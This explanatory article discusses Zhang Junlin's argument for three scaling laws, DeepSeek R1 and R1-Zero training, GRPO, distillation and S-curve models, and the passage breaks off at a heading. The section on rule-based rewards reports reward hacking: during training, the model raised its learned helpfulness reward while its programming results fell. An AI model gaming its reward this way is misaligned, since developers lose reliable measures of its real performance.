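# Zhang Junlin's analysis of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

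## Who Zhang Junlin is and what he was responding to

Zhang Junlin (张俊林) is an AI researcher at Sina Weibo, the Chinese company that runs the social network Weibo. In early 2025 he wrote an essay on what the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, implied for scaling laws, which are fitted relations between the resources that go into a model and its measured performance. He mainly argued that the field now had three scaling laws. The familiar one covers pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. The second covers the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model produces answers, receives a score and shifts towards answers that score well. The third covers the computation a model uses while answering a question. He expected performance under each law to follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then reaching a ceiling.

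Zhang wrote the essay in response to DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek had few chips by the standards of its American rivals, so many people took R1's success as a sign that huge computing budgets no longer mattered. If there are three scaling laws, though, that conclusion is too simple, because one kind of spending can stop producing gains while another is just starting to produce them.

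Two technical reports from Sina Weibo list Junlin Zhang as the last author, with a company address for correspondence. The first, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presents VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The Weibo team trained it from a small existing model for $7,800, not counting the cost of the original model, and compared it with R1, which is more than 400 times larger. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 80.3 to R1's 79.8, effectively a tie. Its lead was wider on the 2025 AIME (74.4 to 70.0) and on HMMT, a harder student contest (50.4 to 41.7). The team acknowledges that it is considerably behind large models in general knowledge.

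The second report, *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026 and describes a model twice the size of the first. Both projects combine reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. So Zhang works on the techniques he wrote about, at a very small scale. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists a "junlin zhang" among the members of WeiboAI, the team's account there.

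His earlier career is harder to establish. *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2020) cites a Junlin Zhang as co-author of the paper on FiBiNET, a model that predicts whether a user will click on an item. Such work would suit someone at a social network, but the citation does not list an employer. Zhang is often described as chief scientist at Sina Weibo, but neither VibeThinker report includes that title. The reports do not mention the essay either. The essayist and the Weibo author are probably the same person, but the only evidence is their shared name, field and subject.

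### The essay and the record of it

The best source on what Zhang wrote is his friend Li Wei, who signs as 立委 and publishes on Tencent Cloud's developer site. In *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, Li Wei (立委, 2025) replied to the essay on 14 February and disagreed with part of it. In a follow-up on 3 March, *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (2025), Li Wei recounts a conversation with Zhang and calls him one of the earliest advocates in China of the three-curve view, though this is a friend's judgement. The February reply does show that Zhang had an audience, since Li Wei quotes a Professor Bai and a Dr. Lu, who had both joined the discussion.

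| Date | Text or occasion | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between R1's release in January and 14 February 2025 | Essay, 从Deepseek R1看Scaling Law ("Looking at the Future of Scaling Laws through DeepSeek R1") | Original place of publication unconfirmed | Li Wei, who discusses it and links to it |
| By 3 March 2025 | Conversation about computation at the time of use | Private | Li Wei, who reports it |

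We therefore know Zhang's views on R1 only second-hand, from one person who had his own argument to make. The February reply opens with Professor Bai's five-point summary of the highlights, which covers S-curves and how much knowledge of each kind a body of text contains. The summary is in Bai's words, though it could be mistaken for Zhang's, and it may mix the essay with the talk that followed it.

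An essay on Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, poses a similar problem. It circulates in two English digests, NewBeeNLP's *Do Scaling Laws Still Hold?* and Architect's *Does Scaling Law Still Hold for Grok 3?*. The argument, which has separate scaling laws for pre-training, reinforcement learning and use, could plausibly be Zhang's. But neither digest names him, and the resemblance isn't enough to attribute the argument to him, so it belongs to the wider debate.

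### Three stages and one sum

A school problem is enough to show where each of the three laws would apply. A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Maya buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many does she keep? (She keeps 69.)

In pre-training, developers gather a large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has to predict each token from the ones before it. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025), an overview of the company's papers. That much text will include "12 × 7 = 84" somewhere, and when the model gives 84 too low a probability at that point, training adjusts the parameters to raise it. The result is a base model, which has been trained to continue text, not to solve problems. Given the question about Maya's pens, it may write 69, write 84 and stop, or add another question, since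 questions tend to follow questions on a worksheet.

Reinforcement learning starts from there. Many developers first have the model imitate worked examples, but DeepSeek skipped this step for one of its models, R1-Zero. Suppose the model tries the pens problem eight times and gets it right three times. A program compares each final number with 69 and gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The average score is 0.375, so a correct attempt is 0.625 above average and a wrong one is 0.375 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If the model reached 69 more often when it wrote down 84 along the way, it will learn to write down intermediate steps more often, even though the program checked only the final number. This kind of training can also lead to longer chains of thought.

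The same sum shows where the method runs dry. Once the model answers 69 in eight attempts out of eight, every score equals the average and there is nothing left to reinforce. Eight failures out of eight have the same effect. Zhang's colleagues at Weibo built their training method around this fact. As Xu and colleagues set it out, the method multiplies the learning signal from each problem by a weight,

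$$w = \exp(-\gamma D),$$

where D measures how far the share of correct attempts lies from one half (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probabilities) and γ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the weight falls. At four correct attempts out of eight, D is zero and the weight is 1. At three out of eight D is about 0.03, so the pens problem would keep nearly all of its weight. At seven out of eight D is about 0.32 and the problem counts for less. For the larger VibeThinker, Xu and colleagues also discard, before each phase of reinforcement learning, every problem that the model always or never solves.

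The parameters stay fixed while the model is in use. A user types in the problem, and the model writes that 7 boxes of 12 make 84, and that 84 less 15 leaves 69. The computation used to produce this answer is called test-time compute. Each token takes a roughly similar amount, so a model that reasons for a thousand tokens uses about a hundred times as much as one that replies in ten. Li Wei estimates that R1 might need several times the computation of V3 for the same question. Longer reasoning is only one way to use test-time compute. The Weibo team raised VibeThinker-3B's score on the 2026 AIME from 94.3 to 97.1 with a procedure that assesses the reliability of individual claims at test time.

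Zhang and his friend Li Wei already disagreed about whether test-time compute has its own scaling law. Li pointed out that R1 users could turn reasoning on or off but could not set how much the model did. Zhang agreed that nobody could control the amount at the time. This concession was about the products of early 2025, and it leaves open whether more reasoning would produce better answers if users could choose how much to use.

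For pre-training, the law has a well-known form. Researchers fit a power law,

$$L = a \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{p},$$

in which L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computation spent on training, and a and p are constants taken from the data. Take p = 0.05 for illustration. Doubling the computation multiplies the error by 2 to the power −0.05, or about 0.966, a fall of 3.4 per cent. Ten times the computation buys a fall of 11 per cent. These are poor returns, and they are what the law predicts when it holds perfectly. So when a company spends ten times as much and gets a modest improvement, the law may be working exactly as it should. Much of the public argument in 2025 ran the two things together.

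### From V3 to the quarrel over compute

OpenAI started this line of work in September 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published V3 in December. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Mohanty, it uses 37 billion out of 671 billion. R1 and R1-Zero followed in January 2025. The paper on them was first submitted on 22 January, according to *论文专题讲解:DeepSeek-R1*, a Chinese reading guide by Charles Lv8 (2025). A revised version came out in January 2026.

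DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero on V3's base model and kept its architecture, so any gains over that model in mathematics or programming did not come from more parameters or another round of pre-training. This made the comparison close to a controlled one for anyone who suspected that reinforcement learning was a separate source of progress, with its own returns.

The public asked the cruder question of whether AI still needed so many chips. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of them, fell 17 per cent in one day, and the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss on record for a company listed in the United States. Li Guojie (李国杰, 2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek"), recounts the fall and concludes that DeepSeek broke the superstition that vast computing power and investment were the only way forward.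 In Li's view, it opened a period in which algorithms and model design come first, though Li still wanted computing power to grow, but more rationally. In the same journal, Wu, Liao and Zhao (2025), in *DeepSeek 技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势* ("DeepSeek's technical innovations and trends in artificial general intelligence"), asked whether scaling laws that depend on model size still worked.

American commentary appeared just as quickly. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025), published on 28 January, quotes Abhishek Nagaraj of Berkeley's business school, who said the investment rested on a theoretical assumption that if you double the computation, the quality of the model rises "in kind of the same way". That is looser than anything the fitted curves support, as the 3.4 per cent above suggests, but it probably describes fairly well what many investors believed. Researchers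 had a better reason for doubt. MIT CSAIL's seminar notice *A few investigations into the future of LLM scaling* says that large base models no longer showed the same jumps on benchmarks, and that some people were proposing test-time scaling as the replacement.

xAI released Grok 3 on 18 February, Beijing time, four days after Li Wei's first reply to Zhang. It was the obvious test because xAI had bought chips on an enormous scale. *马斯克发布的Grok3模型* (2025), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, put Grok 3's computation at 263 times that of V3 and criticised the model for failing to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. One such error is weak evidence, and the same article reports that xAI's own figures placed Grok 3 ahead of every mainstream model in mathematics, science and programming.

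The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3* read the release the opposite way, as a win for computing power. The newsletter argued that DeepSeek relied on clever engineering because it had no choice, and that it would have gotten much better results with a cluster of 100,000 chips like xAI's. Nobody can test that claim, but the argument is partly sound. A company that learns to train cheaply can still gain from more chips, so V3's low training cost and Grok 3's heavy spending are not really evidence against each other.

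The unsigned Grok 3 essay takes a position between these two. According to NewBeeNLP's digest, pre-training has slowed because fresh data is scarce, and a larger model would still be better, but the improvement would be poor value for money. The essay ranks test-time scaling as bringing the most improvement for the same money, followed by reinforcement learning and then pre-training. It suggests that xAI may have paid for a giant base model because reinforcement learning achieves more on a larger base, which would make up for the expense later. Architect's version also presents this as a hypothesis, and neither digest gives measurements to support the ranking.

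The Chinese trade report *算力集群Scaling Law(尺度规律)还奏效么?* ("Does the scaling law for computing clusters still work?") describes the shock at the news that DeepSeek had trained V3 on only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The industry had expected to build clusters of a thousand chips, then ten thousand, then a hundred thousand. It began to doubt scaling but did not abandon it. Over the following months, customers came to want a different kind of computing. Data centres that had stood partly empty in 2024 filled up once companies began to run DeepSeek's models, and a senior vice-president at the server maker Inspur said that demand for computing to run models was quickly overtaking demand for computing to train them.

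## What R1-Zero, rule-based rewards and distillation showed

To support the second scaling law, the one for reinforcement learning, Zhang needed an example of such training achieving a great deal by itself, and R1-Zero was the clearest public one. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) that it left out worked examples because it suspected that human reasoning habits would limit what the model tried.

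### How R1-Zero was trained

Each question came in a short template that told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but not how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer two scores. For accuracy, the program compared the final answer with the known one or ran submitted code against test cases. For format, it checked that the tags were in place. DeepSeek added the two scores with equal weight. This kind of reward is called rule-based because a fixed check computes it, without a second trained model.

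Training then compares each answer with the group's average, as in the pens problem, but also divides by the spread of the scores. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An answer's advantage, the push it receives, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. Suppose the model tries the pens problem four times, and each check is worth one point.

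| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 69, no tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 84, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 84, no tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The second answer is right but gets no push, so early in training the tags are rewarded as much as correct arithmetic. Once every answer has tags, their rewards differ only by accuracy, and the rarer result always gets the larger push. If one answer in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three are correct, each gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

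Training adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big].$$

G is the number of answers in the group, and ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip stops a good answer from counting for more once ρ passes 1 + ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which allows an elevenfold rise, because a smaller value discarded the signal from many tokens. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. Its weight β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over a long run.

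An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That is hard when the first model may later contradict what it has written. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO was therefore better mostly because it took less computing and was easier to use.

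### What it gained and what R1 repaired

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. V3, which went through conventional further training instead, scored 39.2 per cent. On MATH, a problem set with five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon passed 90 per cent on the easier levels and rose from about 55 to 90 per cent on the hardest.

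Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and surged after step 8,000, in what DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". But at about step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it credits this change with a jump in both length and score. Because the two events are so close together, the higher limit may well explain part of what looked like a spontaneous discovery.

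R1-Zero was not very useful as a product. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it scored 46.6, below its base model's 58.6. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems and measured each intermediate version. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses another model to judge the quality of open-ended answers.

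| Version | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model, then imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model again, then imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
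| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The readable examples began as R1-Zero's own output. DeepSeek kept the answers that were correct and legible, and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made programming slightly worse. R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it scored lower on some hard tests. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8 and R1-Zero scored 88.1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 and R1-Zero scored 75.8.

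Zhang's view of this particular experiment is unknown. Li Wei reports only Zhang's general view that reinforcement learning has its own scaling law. Professor Bai's summary adds that ordinary text contains few examples of logical reasoning, so using more and more computing power to extract them is inefficient, and that reinforcement learning with synthetic data is "a more rational approach". *Can S‑Curve Theory Explain the Limits of Large‑Model Scaling Laws?*, an unsigned digest from Architect that closely resembles the accounts of Zhang's essay, also gives reinforcement learning its own curve but doesn't mention R1-Zero.

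Bai's claim fits the evidence well. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems roughly doubled the AIME score that conventional training had reached from the same base model. The claim about a scaling law needs results at many levels of training compute, and R1-Zero was one run on one base model. It showed that the method worked at a large scale, but it didn't show how the gains would grow with more compute.

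### Why a simple check was enough

A reward model is a second network that predicts how good an answer is. DeepSeek decided against training one for reasoning tasks because a model under heavy training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. The team saw reward hacking when it used a reward model for helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

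R1 does use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final round. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey since updated to cover R1) argues that this became feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

DeepSeek also tried two methods that were more elaborate, and both failed. The first was to reward each step of the reasoning as well as the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to produce in bulk. Training a model to judge the steps brought back reward hacking. The second was tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a program explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones. Text allows far more continuations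 at each point than a board game does. The search also needs a model that can tell promising fragments from poor ones, which DeepSeek found difficult to train. The team doesn't claim that either approach is hopeless, and it suggests that tree search could still help R1 when it answers questions.

Others have since given similar explanations for the success of simple rewards. In TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失* ("After leaving Alibaba, Lin Junyang looks back for the first time on Qwen's gains and losses"), Lin, who worked on the Qwen models, argues that large-scale reinforcement learning needs deterministic, stable feedback, which is why mathematics, code and logic became central. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* makes the same point and adds that the ideas were not new, but better tools and stronger base models had made them work.

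Li Wei's reply doesn't give Zhang's opinion of rule-based rewards. Zhang's colleagues at Weibo rely on them, since the weighting in VibeThinker starts from the share of correct attempts.

DeepSeek chose training questions whose answers a program could check. It used 26,000 mathematics problems with definite answers and left out proofs because it couldn't mark them reliably. The 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark. But a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the program gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer reached by sound reasoning.

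A check can also be too slow for this method. Software repairs can be checked with tests, but the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved on V3 only from 42.0 to 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

DeepSeek can extend the method by having a language model compare an answer with a known reference answer. This resists reward hacking fairly well when the answers are a phrase or a sentence long, but it does not work for essays or fiction, which have no single correct answer. For such tasks DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It calls pure reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge. Charles Lv8 therefore describes the paper's main result as showing that large models can discover longer, more reflective reasoning for themselves as long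 as the task has a reliable checker.

The benefits can still spread to tasks that the training never scored. R1-Zero scored 82.3 on FRAMES, which asks questions about long documents, compared with 73.3 for V3. Training on checkable problems evidently gave the model habits that help elsewhere, but the benefits are uneven, since it follows instructions poorly.

### Passing the reasoning on as text

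Once a model can reason at length, its written chains of thought can be used to train other models. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several answers per question from a partly trained version of R1 and keeping the correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, drawn in part from V3's training data. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the set totals about 4.3 billion, roughly 1/3,400 of the amount used to train V3's base model.

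Producing this text took 5,000 hours of chip time, or $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. The sum is small because the expensive work had already been done. The two rounds of training for R1-Zero and R1 cost another $284,000 at the same price. These figures exclude the cost of the base model.

DeepSeek then trained six open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It scored well below GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (33.8 to 49.9). In programming, it scored lower on the benchmark LiveCodeBench (16.9 to 32.9) but had a higher Codeforces rating (954 to 759).

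These results left open whether a smaller model could have done as well if trained directly with reinforcement learning. To find out, DeepSeek used R1-Zero's method to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. At 512 answers per step, the model generated over five million answers. DeepSeek trained the distilled version of the same model with two or three passes over the 800,000 examples.

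| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation gave better results on every test, and much better results on the AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models do better when they learn from a strong one, but that surpassing the strongest existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. The first conclusion rests on a single run of each kind. The second is almost a matter of logic, because good chains of thought must exist before a model can learn from them.

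Dev3 is even stronger evidence for the importance of the training text. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on the 800,000 examples alone, and it scored 78.1 on the AIME, level with R1-Zero. By imitating the examples, a fresh copy of the base model could learn reasoning that had taken over 10,000 steps of trial and error to develop.

Distillation transfers fairly specific abilities, though. A chart in 52nlp's Chinese translation of the January 2025 version of the paper shows the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scoring far above V3 on the AIME (72.6 to 39.2) but below it on SWE-bench Verified (36.8 to 42.0) and slightly below it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (87.4 to 88.5).

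Nothing under Zhang's name gives his view of how much computation it would take to improve other base models with R1's text. According to NewBeeNLP's digest, the unsigned Grok 3 essay says that developers commonly train a base model on long chains of thought from a stronger model such as R1, either during pre-training or after it, and that this takes only modest computation. DeepSeek's figures support this for training after pre-training.

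DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, but said that doing so could raise their scores substantially. Zhang's team at Weibo later provided a test of this with VibeThinker-1.5B, which combines distillation and reinforcement learning. It scored 80.3 on the same AIME on which DeepSeek's distilled model of that size scored 28.9. The team changed other things as well, so the whole gain can't be credited to the combination, but having only 1.5 billion parameters clearly did not limit models to the scores they reached in early 2025.

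### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Training may have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that the base model couldn't, or it may have made it reliably solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Either could explain the rise from 15.6 to 77.9, and a single-attempt score can't distinguish them. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts will solve it at least once in 64 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent. If training makes it succeed nearly every time, its single-attempt score rises sharply even though it could already solve the problem.

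The informative comparison is therefore between many attempts by the base model and many by the trained one. DeepSeek reports that R1 solves 79.8 per cent of AIME problems on an average attempt and 90.0 per cent when only one of 64 attempts needs to be correct, but it doesn't give the 64-attempt figure for the base model.

Several facts favour the second explanation. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's base model had already been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in the training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also writes there that the base model could generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones.

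*DeepSeek-R1-Zero-671B*, a later attempt to reproduce R1-Zero on the same base model, notes that a prompt alone sometimes produced the tagged format before any training. R1-Zero scored higher than its base model on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.3 against 20.1). Training on mathematics and code can hardly have taught it those facts, so it must have become better at retrieving what it already knew.

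The base model also has to be good enough. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The RLHF Book lecture likewise puts the threshold at base models from about 2024 onwards. The advantage formula explains why there should be a threshold. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 0.16 per cent chance of containing a correct one, and without a correct answer the accuracy score provides no training signal.

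The same arithmetic still allows real growth. Success on easier problems strengthens habits such as checking a result, which can raise the odds of solving a harder problem from one in 10,000 to one in 50, and training can then work on that problem directly. After thousands of steps, the model may regularly produce solutions that its base model would almost never have found. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, because a base model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability.

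DeepSeek also has a result that is hard to attribute to reasoning learned from other models' output. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1 and therefore before text from reasoning models could spread across the web. The trained model scored 22.3 on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 on the 2025 AIME, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 and 4.6. A general model of the same size had gained nothing from reinforcement learning, so specialised pre-training in mathematics probably made the difference.

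On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens and combines skills from pre-training, though it can go somewhat beyond them. Zhang's three laws are therefore not independent. A company that has reached the limits of reinforcement learning and test-time compute could raise both limits by returning to pre-training, as the unsigned Grok 3 essay suggests.

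## Why he expected growth in S-curves

Zhang argued that no scaling law continues forever. In his view, pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute each follow an S-curve, and one curve can start to rise as another flattens, so progress could continue even though every source of it eventually runs out. Li Wei attributes the three laws to Zhang, and Professor Bai's summary gives some of the reasoning. The formulas come only from Architect's unsigned digest, so they may not be Zhang's.

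Bai expects limits because physical laws don't allow endless growth from endlessly adding resources. This is true of everything, so it isn't very informative about AI. Pre-training has a more specific limit: most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect model would sometimes fail to predict the next token. Neither point shows how close the limit is.

### The logistic curve

For each stage, Architect models performance P as a function of computation C:

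$$P(C) = \frac{P_{max}}{1 + e^{-K(C - C_0)}}.$$

P_max is the ceiling. C₀ is the midpoint, where performance is half the ceiling and rises fastest. K is the steepness, and performance rises from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling over about 4.4/K units of computation. With a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 10 and a steepness of 1, performance is 12 at C = 8, 50 at C = 10, 88 at C = 12 and 98 at C = 14, after which four more units add less than two points.

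Pre-training doesn't follow this curve, at least by its usual measure, the model's error. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how this error falls along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A power law has no slow start or midpoint, and its returns shrink from the beginning. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, notes that the early studies traced such lines over eight orders of magnitude of computation. A single logistic curve in C could not stay gradual over anything like that range.

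Zhang's view is easier to defend for test scores. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds in 11 per cent, at 90 per cent in 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent in 90 per cent. So as the model steadily improves on the steps, its score rises slowly at first and then quickly, and it must eventually level off because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

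### Why reasoning comes late

Zhang's argument also involves a second set of curves, for abilities within pre-training. In Bai's summary, language comes first because ordinary text is full of it. Common sense is sparser and takes more computing power, and logical reasoning is sparser still. Architect calls the underlying quantity ability density and defines it as

$$D_A = \frac{n_A}{T},$$

where T is the number of tokens in the training text and n_A is how many of them help to teach ability A. A higher density gives a steeper curve. (The "capability density" proposed at Tsinghua University is a different idea, the level of capability per parameter of a model.)

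Architect doesn't derive the link between density and steepness, but a simple assumption will do it. Suppose a model learns an ability only from the relevant tokens. After T tokens in all, it has seen D_A × T relevant ones. If performance is a logistic function of that number, with steepness k and midpoint n₀, then in terms of all training tokens

$$K_A = kD_A, \qquad T_A = \frac{n_0}{D_A},$$

where T_A is the new midpoint. So density affects when an ability arrives as well as how fast it grows. Say half of all tokens carry a signal for language and one in fifty carries a signal for reasoning, and that either ability needs 100 billion relevant tokens to get halfway. Language gets there after 200 billion tokens of training, and reasoning after 5 trillion.

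The proposed remedy is to raise the density by adding more code, mathematics and scientific problems. If reasoning's share rises from one token in fifty to one in ten, its midpoint falls from 5 trillion tokens to 1 trillion. Even if all the added material replaces language text, language's midpoint only rises from 200 billion to about 238 billion, so on these assumptions reasoning gains much more than language loses.

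Architect also recommends putting much of this material in the annealing stage, late in pre-training, when developers make progressively smaller adjustments to the model. This supposedly raises the steepness for reasoning for a while. The density formula doesn't explain the timing, because a reasoning token counts the same early or late. The model may retain late material better because less training follows to overwrite it, but that is a separate hypothesis.

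Developers change the data mixture during training. In *MiMo*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core Team (2025) used a three-stage mixture to strengthen reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. Xiaomi also changed how it processed the data and what the model had to predict, so the result doesn't show the effect of the mixture alone. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math is better evidence of that effect, because reinforcement learning worked on that mathematical model but failed on a general model of the same size.

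In a post covered by Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law* ("Zhipu's founder Tang Jie on scaling laws"), Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, cites 2025 work by Roberts and colleagues. They found that tasks based on memory favour more parameters, while reasoning tasks favour more data. This is further evidence for separate curves for knowledge and reasoning, but a single axis for computation doesn't show the important choice between more parameters and more data.

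Density is also hard to measure. Li Wei points out that even "cat chases mouse" involves species, predation, movement and grammatical roles, so one token can carry signals for several abilities. Li uses this to explain why models kept improving as their training text grew from hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, despite its repetition. But *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, a study of over 400 models, attributes slowing gains partly to "high data density", meaning redundant information. More mathematics should therefore help only if it differs from the mathematics already in the training data.

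### What happens when the curves are added

Architect claims that the sum of several S-curves is itself an S-curve with a higher ceiling, so pre-training as a whole must follow one too, but such a sum is not generally an S-curve. Two logistic curves add up to another logistic curve only if they have the same midpoint and steepness. Two curves of equal height and steepness K still look like a single S if their midpoints are less than about 2.6/K apart. If the midpoints are farther apart, growth speeds up twice, with a slower stretch in between.

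The language and reasoning curves above are much further apart. In this example, each has a ceiling of 50 points, and k is 0.1 per billion relevant tokens.

| Training tokens | Language | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 300 billion | 49.7 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| 1 trillion | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 trillion | 50.0 | 0.9 | 50.9 |
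| 5 trillion | 50.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 7 trillion | 50.0 | 49.1 | 99.1 |

The total rises in steps. Tripling the text from 100 billion tokens to 300 billion adds 49 points, and the next tenfold increase adds about one. A developer who stopped at 1 trillion tokens would see that the total had levelled off and might reasonably conclude that more pre-training would not help, even though half the possible gain was still to come.

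So the claim about sums conflicts with the claim about density, because large differences in density separate the curves. Zhang's broader argument still holds, and it depends on the staircase, because if all the curves merged into one S, growth would level off once and not rise again. The sum of a fixed set of curves still has a ceiling, but that limits progress only if nobody finds another curve to add.

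Real pre-training doesn't show such long flat stretches, and Zou (2025), in *Can We Derive Scaling Law From First Principles?*, offers a reason. Zou treats language as a very long list of patterns, where the pattern at rank k has a frequency proportional to k^−α, with α greater than 1. The model learns common patterns first, and what it has yet to learn of each one shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the pattern's frequency, raised to a power β. After training time τ, it has mastered patterns up to a rank of roughly τ^(1/(αβ)). The remaining error comes mostly from the rarer ones, which gives

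$$L \propto \tau^{-(\alpha - 1)/(\alpha\beta)}.$$

This is a power law. With β = 1 and α of about 1.05, its exponent is 0.05, the value used for illustration earlier. Learning levels off for each pattern, but there are so many patterns, and their frequencies fall so gradually, that some are always being learned and the overall curve has no plateaus. Zou's model keeps the most persuasive part of the ability density idea, that models learn rare things later, without requiring pre-training as a whole to follow an S-curve.

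### Two curves or three

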